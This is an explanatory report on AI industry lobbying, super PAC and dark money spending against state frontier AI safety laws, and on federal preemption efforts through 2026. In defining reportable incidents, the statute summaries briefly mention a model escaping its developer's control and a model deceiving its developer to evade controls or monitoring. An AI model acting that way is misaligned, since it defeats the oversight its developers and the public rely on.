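# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending against state AI safety laws

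## State AI safety laws and the legal routes for political money

Since 2025, AI companies, their executives and their investors have spent record amounts of money on American politics, much of it to stop or override state laws on the safety of the most capable AI systems. A rival camp, which the AI company Anthropic helps fund, has spent money to defend such laws. The spending raises the question of whether a few firms and investors can outweigh voters in setting the rules for AI.

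*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, puts AI donors' gifts ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections at more than $180 million. All of it went to super PACs and dark money groups, which can take gifts of any size. The total combines money from opposing camps, including OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as Anthropic. Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) that the industry's main super PACs want a single national framework in place of state rules, arguing that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage.

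### What the state laws require

A state AI safety law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to prevent or report severe harm. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California passed the first such law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

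AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a public database of AI laws, contains two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only well-funded organisations can buy. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety plan, and only they face the law's fines.

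These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Job losses, deepfakes, chatbots that harm children and the electricity bills of data centres all fall outside this definition, so the laws don't address much of what voters complain about when it comes to AI.

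A large developer's core duty under the statute is to write a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, post it online and follow it. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only in-house. No official approves the plan, and the statute sets no minimum level of safety, but a company that violates its published plan is breaking the law. The company may change the plan, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

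When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Few kinds of incident are reportable. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only kind that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

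SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting evidence of a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their complaint. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

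The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million while the bill was in progress, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

New York rewrote its law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, to follow California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version on December 19, 2025 and the replacement text on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).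 All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
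| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has some features that California's law lacks. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, and if it is a private company, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The developers jointly fund a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and that office can write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on New York's general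 labour law against retaliation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest because it requires an annual outside audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance, which mostly means whether the company followed its own plan, so an auditor could find a company with a weak plan fully compliant.

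Voters can read companies' safety plans and model reports, but not their incident reports. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and officials will publish only anonymised totals, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Voters therefore cannot learn from the state whether a particular company has reported a serious failure.

### Why the states acted first

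Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of frontier models. SB 53 followed a failed attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. By July 2026, a de facto national framework was emerging from state capitals rather than Washington, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The White House has opposed this trend with an executive order of December 11, 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act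 for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

Part of the reason for the gap is procedural. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the US Senate, while a state legislature under one party's control can pass a bill in a single session. Pritzker gave a different reason when he signed the Illinois act, saying that Congress had not acted because many of its members were "captive to special interests" that make money when nobody regulates the industry (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). His explanation is close to the claim under test, but he has a stake in it, and his own bill fits it poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, and it passed the Illinois House with no votes against.

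*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, names only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. Connecticut also enacted an AI law in 2026, SB 5, but it covers AI in general. The three states' frontier laws have national reach because developers sell the same models everywhere, so a safety plan written for California serves for the whole country. New York's act applies to any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A few hundred state legislators, most of whom run cheap campaigns that few people follow, therefore have a say over some of the most valuable companies in the world, which makes their elections and committee hearings worth a great deal of money to those companies.

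### Lobbying, contributions and company PACs

An investor with large holdings in frontier developers might have $10 million to spend on politics before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. That is ten times the largest fine California can impose for one violation of SB 53. Federal law allows several ways to spend the money, which differ in how much they limit the amount and how much of the spending the public can trace.

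Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence law or policy. Anyone, including a company, may pay for it, and there is no limit on the amount. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a lobbying firm to register once a client pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists to register once it spends more than $16,000. They must file reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. If the investor hired a firm and spent the $10 million evenly over 2026, a voter on election day could look up three quarterly reports naming the investor as the client. Each would list about $2.5 million, the names of the lobbyists, the bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The fourth report would arrive in January 2027. The reports would not name the officials the lobbyists met or show whether the investor was for or against a bill. The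 reported amounts mostly exclude advertising that urges the public to call their representatives, and lobbying of state legislatures is recorded in separate state registers with their own rules.

A direct contribution, which is a gift to a candidate's own campaign, is the most tightly restricted route. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 in all, because the primary and the general election count separately. Companies may not give to federal candidates. Campaigns must list every donor of more than $200, with address, occupation and employer, in regular reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers these rules. In the last weeks before an election, they must also report any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. The investor would struggle to spend the money this way. Giving the maximum to both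 major-party nominees for every House and Senate seat on the 2026 ballot would take about $6.6 million, spread over some 940 campaigns at $7,000 each. State candidates are subject to state limits, which vary widely.

A company PAC (political action committee) is a fund that a company sets up to make political contributions, because it cannot make them itself. The company may pay only the PAC's running costs. The money for contributions comes from voluntary gifts by executives, managerial staff and shareholders, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. An established PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. PACs report their donors and recipients to the FEC. As a shareholder, the investor could give $5,000 in 2025 and $5,000 in 2026, which together make up a thousandth of the $10 million.

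### Citizens United, SpeechNow and the super PAC

These limits survive because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may cap contributions to candidates but not independent expenditures. An independent expenditure is spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate and that the spender does not coordinate with any candidate or party. The Court treated this spending as protected political speech, whereas a large contribution could be given in exchange for political favors. After *Buckley*, individuals could spend without limit on independent advertising, but federal law still barred companies and unions from doing so.

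*Citizens United v. FEC*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in January 2010, removed that ban. The case began when a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. In the majority's view, only preventing corruption, by which it meant the exchange of favours for money, could justify a limit. Kennedy wrote that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", reasoning that there is no exchange if the spender has arranged nothing with the candidate. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, answered that corruption includes more than such exchanges, because officials who depend on a spender's goodwill will favour that spender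 even without a bargain.

The ruling let companies spend, but it left open whether many donors could pool unlimited sums in one committee, because any committee that existed to influence elections could still take only $5,000 a year from each person. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, all nine judges of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that limit for groups that make only independent expenditures. They reasoned that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, gifts to such groups cannot corrupt either, so the government has no ground for limiting them. *SpeechNow* concerned gifts from individuals, and the FEC extended the result to companies and unions that summer. This created the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

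The argument assumes that money corrupts only through a bargain. If a super PAC announces that it will spend heavily against any legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill, it needs no contact with any candidate, and legislators who decide not to sponsor one have accepted nothing. Such a threat could change how a whole legislature votes and still fall outside the kind of corruption that the Court allows Congress to prevent. The Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that super PAC money, or its absence, can decide who is able to run and whether the winner later backs a bill that the donors oppose.

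Both courts upheld disclosure requirements, and the argument in *Citizens United* depends partly on them. Kennedy reasoned that if citizens can see promptly who is paying, they can judge the message and hold officials to account. A super PAC must name every donor of more than $200 in a year. It must also report each large purchase of advertising, including which candidate the advertising supports or opposes, within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before the vote. Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits may give to super PACs, but foreign nationals and companies with federal contracts may not. Executives of those companies may still give their own money.

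So the investor could give a super PAC the whole $10 million in one transfer, and the public would see the name, date and amount, though possibly not until after the election. For the 2026 general election, the last report due before the vote covered gifts up to October 14. If the investor gave on October 15, the super PAC could spend the $10 million on advertising in the last two weeks of the campaign. The purchases would become public within a day, but the super PAC would not have to disclose the investor's name until December 3, a month after the election.

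### Dark money groups

A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on politics and does not have to publish its donors. Most are "social welfare" organisations, which are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, or trade associations, which are exempt under section 501(c)(6). They may take any amount from individuals or companies, but election campaigning may not be a social welfare group's primary activity. Tax lawyers commonly read that as less than half of its spending, though the Internal Revenue Service has never set a figure.

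If the investor gives such a group $10 million, the group could spend nearly $5 million on independent expenditures. It would have to report them to the FEC within the same 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines as a super PAC, but it would have to name the investor only if the gift was meant for influencing federal elections. A donor who wants privacy can label the transfer "general support". The other $5 million or so could pay for lobbying, research, or advertisements that praise or attack a politician's record on AI without mentioning voting. Except in the weeks just before an election, the group doesn't have to report those advertisements to the FEC.

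The nonprofit group can also pass money to a super PAC, which then lists the group as its donor. The group's annual tax return for money received in 2026 is due in May 2027, or in November 2027 with an extension. The public copy shows the size of each large gift but not who made it.

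## The case for and against a federal law that overrides the states

A company that opposes state AI safety laws can fight them in fifty legislatures or ask Congress to preempt them all, meaning override them with federal law. Congress has ample power to stop the states from regulating AI, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce and makes valid federal law supreme over state law. People disagree about whether Congress should do this and what it should put in place of the state laws.

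### Three forms of preemption

A moratorium stops states from enforcing their AI laws and puts no federal rules in their place. A replacement standard, or ceiling, sets federal rules and bars states from adding to them. A federal minimum, or floor, sets federal rules but lets states go further, so it overrides only state rules that conflict with it.

A Senate candidate who promises a "national framework" for AI could mean any of three kinds of law. Congress could bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and write no rules of its own, which would end the yearly outside audit that Illinois will require of large developers from 2028. Congress could instead require every large developer to publish a safety plan and forbid states to ask for more. That would also end the Illinois audit, but it would extend the duty to publish a plan nationwide. Or Congress could require the plan and let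 states add to it, in which case Illinois would keep its audit. Any of these laws would fulfill the candidate's promise, so a voter who cares about audits could not tell from the promise whether the Illinois requirement would survive.

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has backed two of these forms of preemption within about a year. In 2025 he supported a moratorium that would have replaced most state AI laws with "essentially nothing", according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a catastrophic risk researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. In 2026 he co-wrote a replacement federal standard that would require audits.

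### The patchwork argument and the replies to it

The industry's case for overriding the states has four premises: differing state rules are costly, especially for small firms; AI is interstate commerce; one national standard would be better than many; and Congress will supply that standard.

The Trump administration makes the same complaint about cost. In a 2026 memo to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the attorney general quoted the view that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is especially hard on start-ups. The complaint has some merit when applied to state AI law as a whole. Colorado, Texas and California have regulated different aspects of AI, including automated decisions, deepfakes and the disclosure of training data, and a start-up that sells nationwide may have to check its product against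 all of these laws.

The cost argument is much weaker against state AI safety laws. Only three states have one, and a start-up that builds on another company's model has no duties under any of them. The laws are also nearly the same. Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical", and where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest rule. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day deadline. It must still file with separate state offices, but that is a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million.

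These laws also require little that large developers were not already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Frontier developers therefore mostly do not face a patchwork of differing state laws yet, but they could. Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as models become more capable, and those laws may differ from California's.

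The White House's interstate commerce argument goes further than the industry needs. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and concludes that states should not regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But cars and food also cross state lines, and states regulate both. Congress can override state rules that affect interstate trade, but those rules usually stand until it does.

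Two Supreme Court cases about California's pork rules show the difference a federal statute can make. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down restrictions on slaughterhouses, including a sales ban, because a federal meat inspection statute expressly barred states from adding such rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. No federal statute overrode the ban, and it treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike.

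A better version of the interstate argument is that a California rule shapes products used by Texans, who cannot vote in California. So far the rule mostly makes companies publish information, which Texans can read too. Texans would have a stronger complaint if California began to decide which models a company may release.

Some supporters of strict AI rules agree that a national standard would be better. Bullock points to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan. California has no realistic way to demand a fuller one. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set a minimum quality for safety plans.

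Bullock also argues that the federal government will intervene whether or not it has a suitable law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The department used powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and Anthropic received no due process.

These are good reasons for a strong federal standard, but a federal minimum would meet them too. Companies want a federal maximum because a minimum would let states add stricter rules. But a maximum would hold states to whatever Congress agreed on when it passed the law. States have found AI laws far easier to pass than Congress has, so if the federal rules proved too weak, the legislatures most able to strengthen them would have lost the power to do so.

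The premise that Congress will set a standard has the least evidence. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress overrode the states and then set no standard, large developers could stop publishing safety plans and would have no legal duty to tell any state that a model had escaped their control.

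An override without federal rules would also reduce companies' incentive to bargain. While state laws are in force, a company that wants uniformity has to offer Congress something in return. After an override, a company that prefers no rules only needs its allies to block the next bill, and 41 senators can usually do that. Voters would struggle to hold anyone responsible, because state legislators would have lost the power to act and members of Congress could blame one another. Congress could avoid a period without rules by delaying any override until the federal rules are working.

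### From the moratorium to the litigation task force

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that promote AI. It would not have replaced the blocked laws with federal safety rules.

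Senators negotiated a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost.

Republicans tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language to block enforcement and that their leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. They dropped it in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the measure "controversial" and described the two sides as "kind of dug in". The language never came to a vote,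 so there is no roll call showing who supported it.

President Trump then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. To carry it out, the attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which began work on January 9, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first identify the law and refer it, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

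The best-documented federal court action since then is against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers AI decisions that disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

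It is unclear whether the task force deserves the credit. Colorado's law was the only one Trump's order singled out, but the department did not answer when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). By July, Colorado had replaced the law with a milder one. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued. The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the New York and Illinois acts, which do not regulate discrimination.

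The White House also kept seeking a deal in Congress. Its March 2026 framework asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and decisions about their own use of AI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that by June the White House was offering to support federal online safety laws in exchange for preemption. The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. These measures address harms other than catastrophic risk, so if the deal had overridden state AI safety laws, it would have worked as a moratorium on rules about catastrophic risk, even though Congress would have passed several new technology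 laws.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was one of the first bipartisan proposals in Congress to combine preemption with safety rules for frontier models. Trahan had strongly supported AI oversight, and Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override.

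The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, it would have put most of SB 53's duties into federal law and added a stronger kind of audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes outside auditors, licensed by the Commerce Department, who would check both whether a company has followed its safety plan and whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois's audit mostly leaves out the second check.

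Trahan's office called the override "federalization", but the draft did not distinguish that from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the bill would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. Safety groups, too, can blur the differences between forms of preemption when it helps them. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", a description that fits a moratorium better than it fits this draft, which left in place state laws on the use of AI and included federal rules.

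ARI had a stronger point about the draft's scope. Bullock would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state safety laws only on subjects that federal safety rules cover. But courts often consider a state law's practical effect as well as its formal subject. In the 2012 pork case, the Supreme Court treated California's sales ban as a command to slaughterhouses because it worked as one in practice.

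Bullock expected courts to interpret the draft similarly, as overriding any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they build a model. Those laws would include a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. The draft had no child safety rules to replace them. Bullock concluded that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. The White House was sceptical of any bill that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

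In late July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares it with the June draft.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Length of override | Three years | No end date |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
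| Outside checks | Licensed auditor within a year, then every six months | Yearly compliance audit; the very largest developers also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Emergency orders to halt a model | No | Yes, for up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |

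The new override is close to the one-to-one trade that Bullock wanted. It spares general laws, rules on the use of AI, and laws that protect minors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of statute the override targets. But it also describes the override as a ban on "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about whether duties already in force would lapse.

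*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) still presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but the sponsors dropped the usual argument about relief for start-ups. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, stressed that the bill covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. If so, relief for start-ups can't be a reason to override the three state safety laws, whose main duties also fall on a handful of companies.

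Bullock called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere but warned that it would be hard to pass. His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements chosen by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, though some contributors also asked for changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

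ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* explains that the override would take effect at once, while the first federal regulations would not be due for 180 days and the market of licensed verifiers would take years to build. ARI also objected that the override had no end date and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The missing end date is the larger concession by those who want stronger rules. Companies would have had to return to Congress after three years to keep their protection from state laws under the June draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave it to supporters of state laws to persuade Congress to give the states their power back.

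### The White House accord and the next Congress

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement made self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures at AI companies, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

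Neither Basu's account nor *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions any term on state law. A voluntary agreement could not override a state statute anyway, because only federal law can do that. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so it could become the basis for a weak replacement standard. For now, state law could strengthen the accord. If a company writes its new promises into the safety plan that SB 53 requires, breaking them becomes a violation for which California's attorney general can seek a fine.

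By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI safety law. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

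In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the state patchwork to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. A moratorium now looks unlikely, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. Many Democrats would prefer a federal minimum that let states go further, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

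A replacement standard is therefore the most plausible form of preemption, though not a likely one. Democrats are not united behind it. The House Democrats' AI commission said the June draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Supporters of state laws also have less reason to hurry than they did in 2025. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins, and if Congress does nothing, all three state laws will remain in force.

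## Federal lobbying by AI companies

AI companies regularly lobby the members of Congress who will decide whether to override the state laws. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Each company reports one total for everything it lobbies on, from chip exports to copyright, so these figures don't show how much was spent opposing state AI safety laws.

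### What a lobbying report contains

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 gives a single total of $1.97 million for the quarter's lobbying. It lists a dozen numbered bills and many broader matters under seven subject headings, including defence, health care and labour. It also names seven lobbyists, who had contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

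Anthropic's report doesn't show how much of the $1.97 million, if any, was spent on preemption, because the official form has no space for dividing the total among subjects. Preemption would probably fall under the entry "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Several of the bills that Anthropic named concern exports of advanced chips, and others concern children's safety online, military AI or job losses.

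OpenAI discloses less. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and gives the subjects as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, but names no bills. During that quarter, Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and President Trump issued his order against state AI laws. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted both chambers and the White House, but the report doesn't show whether they discussed the preemption proposal or the order. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires bill numbers only "to the maximum extent practicable".

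Federal lobbying disclosures don't name everyone who lobbies. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, an employee counts as a lobbyist only after contacting covered officials more than once and spending at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who spends two days a month meeting senators is well below the 20 percent threshold. The company should include the cost of those days in its reported lobbying total but need not name the executive. Most career civil servants are not covered officials, so conversations with them don't count as lobbying contacts.

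### Spending outside the reports

Companies generally leave public advertising, state lobbying, grants to think tanks and gifts to super PACs out of their federal lobbying totals. Gifts to a president's inauguration are also left out, and companies with registered lobbyists disclose them in a separate report, which they file twice a year. Campaign Legal Center dates the AI industry's heavy political spending to late 2024, when companies and executives began giving to Trump's inaugural fund. Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million of his own money. Altman's gift appears only in the inaugural committee's filing.

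Trade associations also complicate the totals. A company must include in its reported lobbying spending the share of its membership dues that an association spends on lobbying, according to slides by the lawyer Ken Gross. The association reports the same money in its own total, without showing which member's priorities it was pursuing. The Data Center Coalition, whose members develop data centres, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Adding that figure to the members' own totals would count some dues twice. Most of an association's spending on research and public advertising is missing from both its own reports and its members' reports.

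Companies may choose between accounting methods when they report lobbying expenses. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) used the definition of lobbying in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers only lobbying of federal officials. Nvidia (2026) used a definition from the tax code, which also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public. Nvidia's total may therefore include costs that Anthropic's excludes.

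### Totals from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying before 2024. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, according to PowerMap (2026), a site that compiles lobbying data. Anthropic spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Meta, which had lobbied on a large scale for years, spent about $19 million. The table shows later spending in millions of dollars.

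| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.76 | about 0.7 | about 0.7 | about 24 |
| 2025 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 26.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 6.0 |

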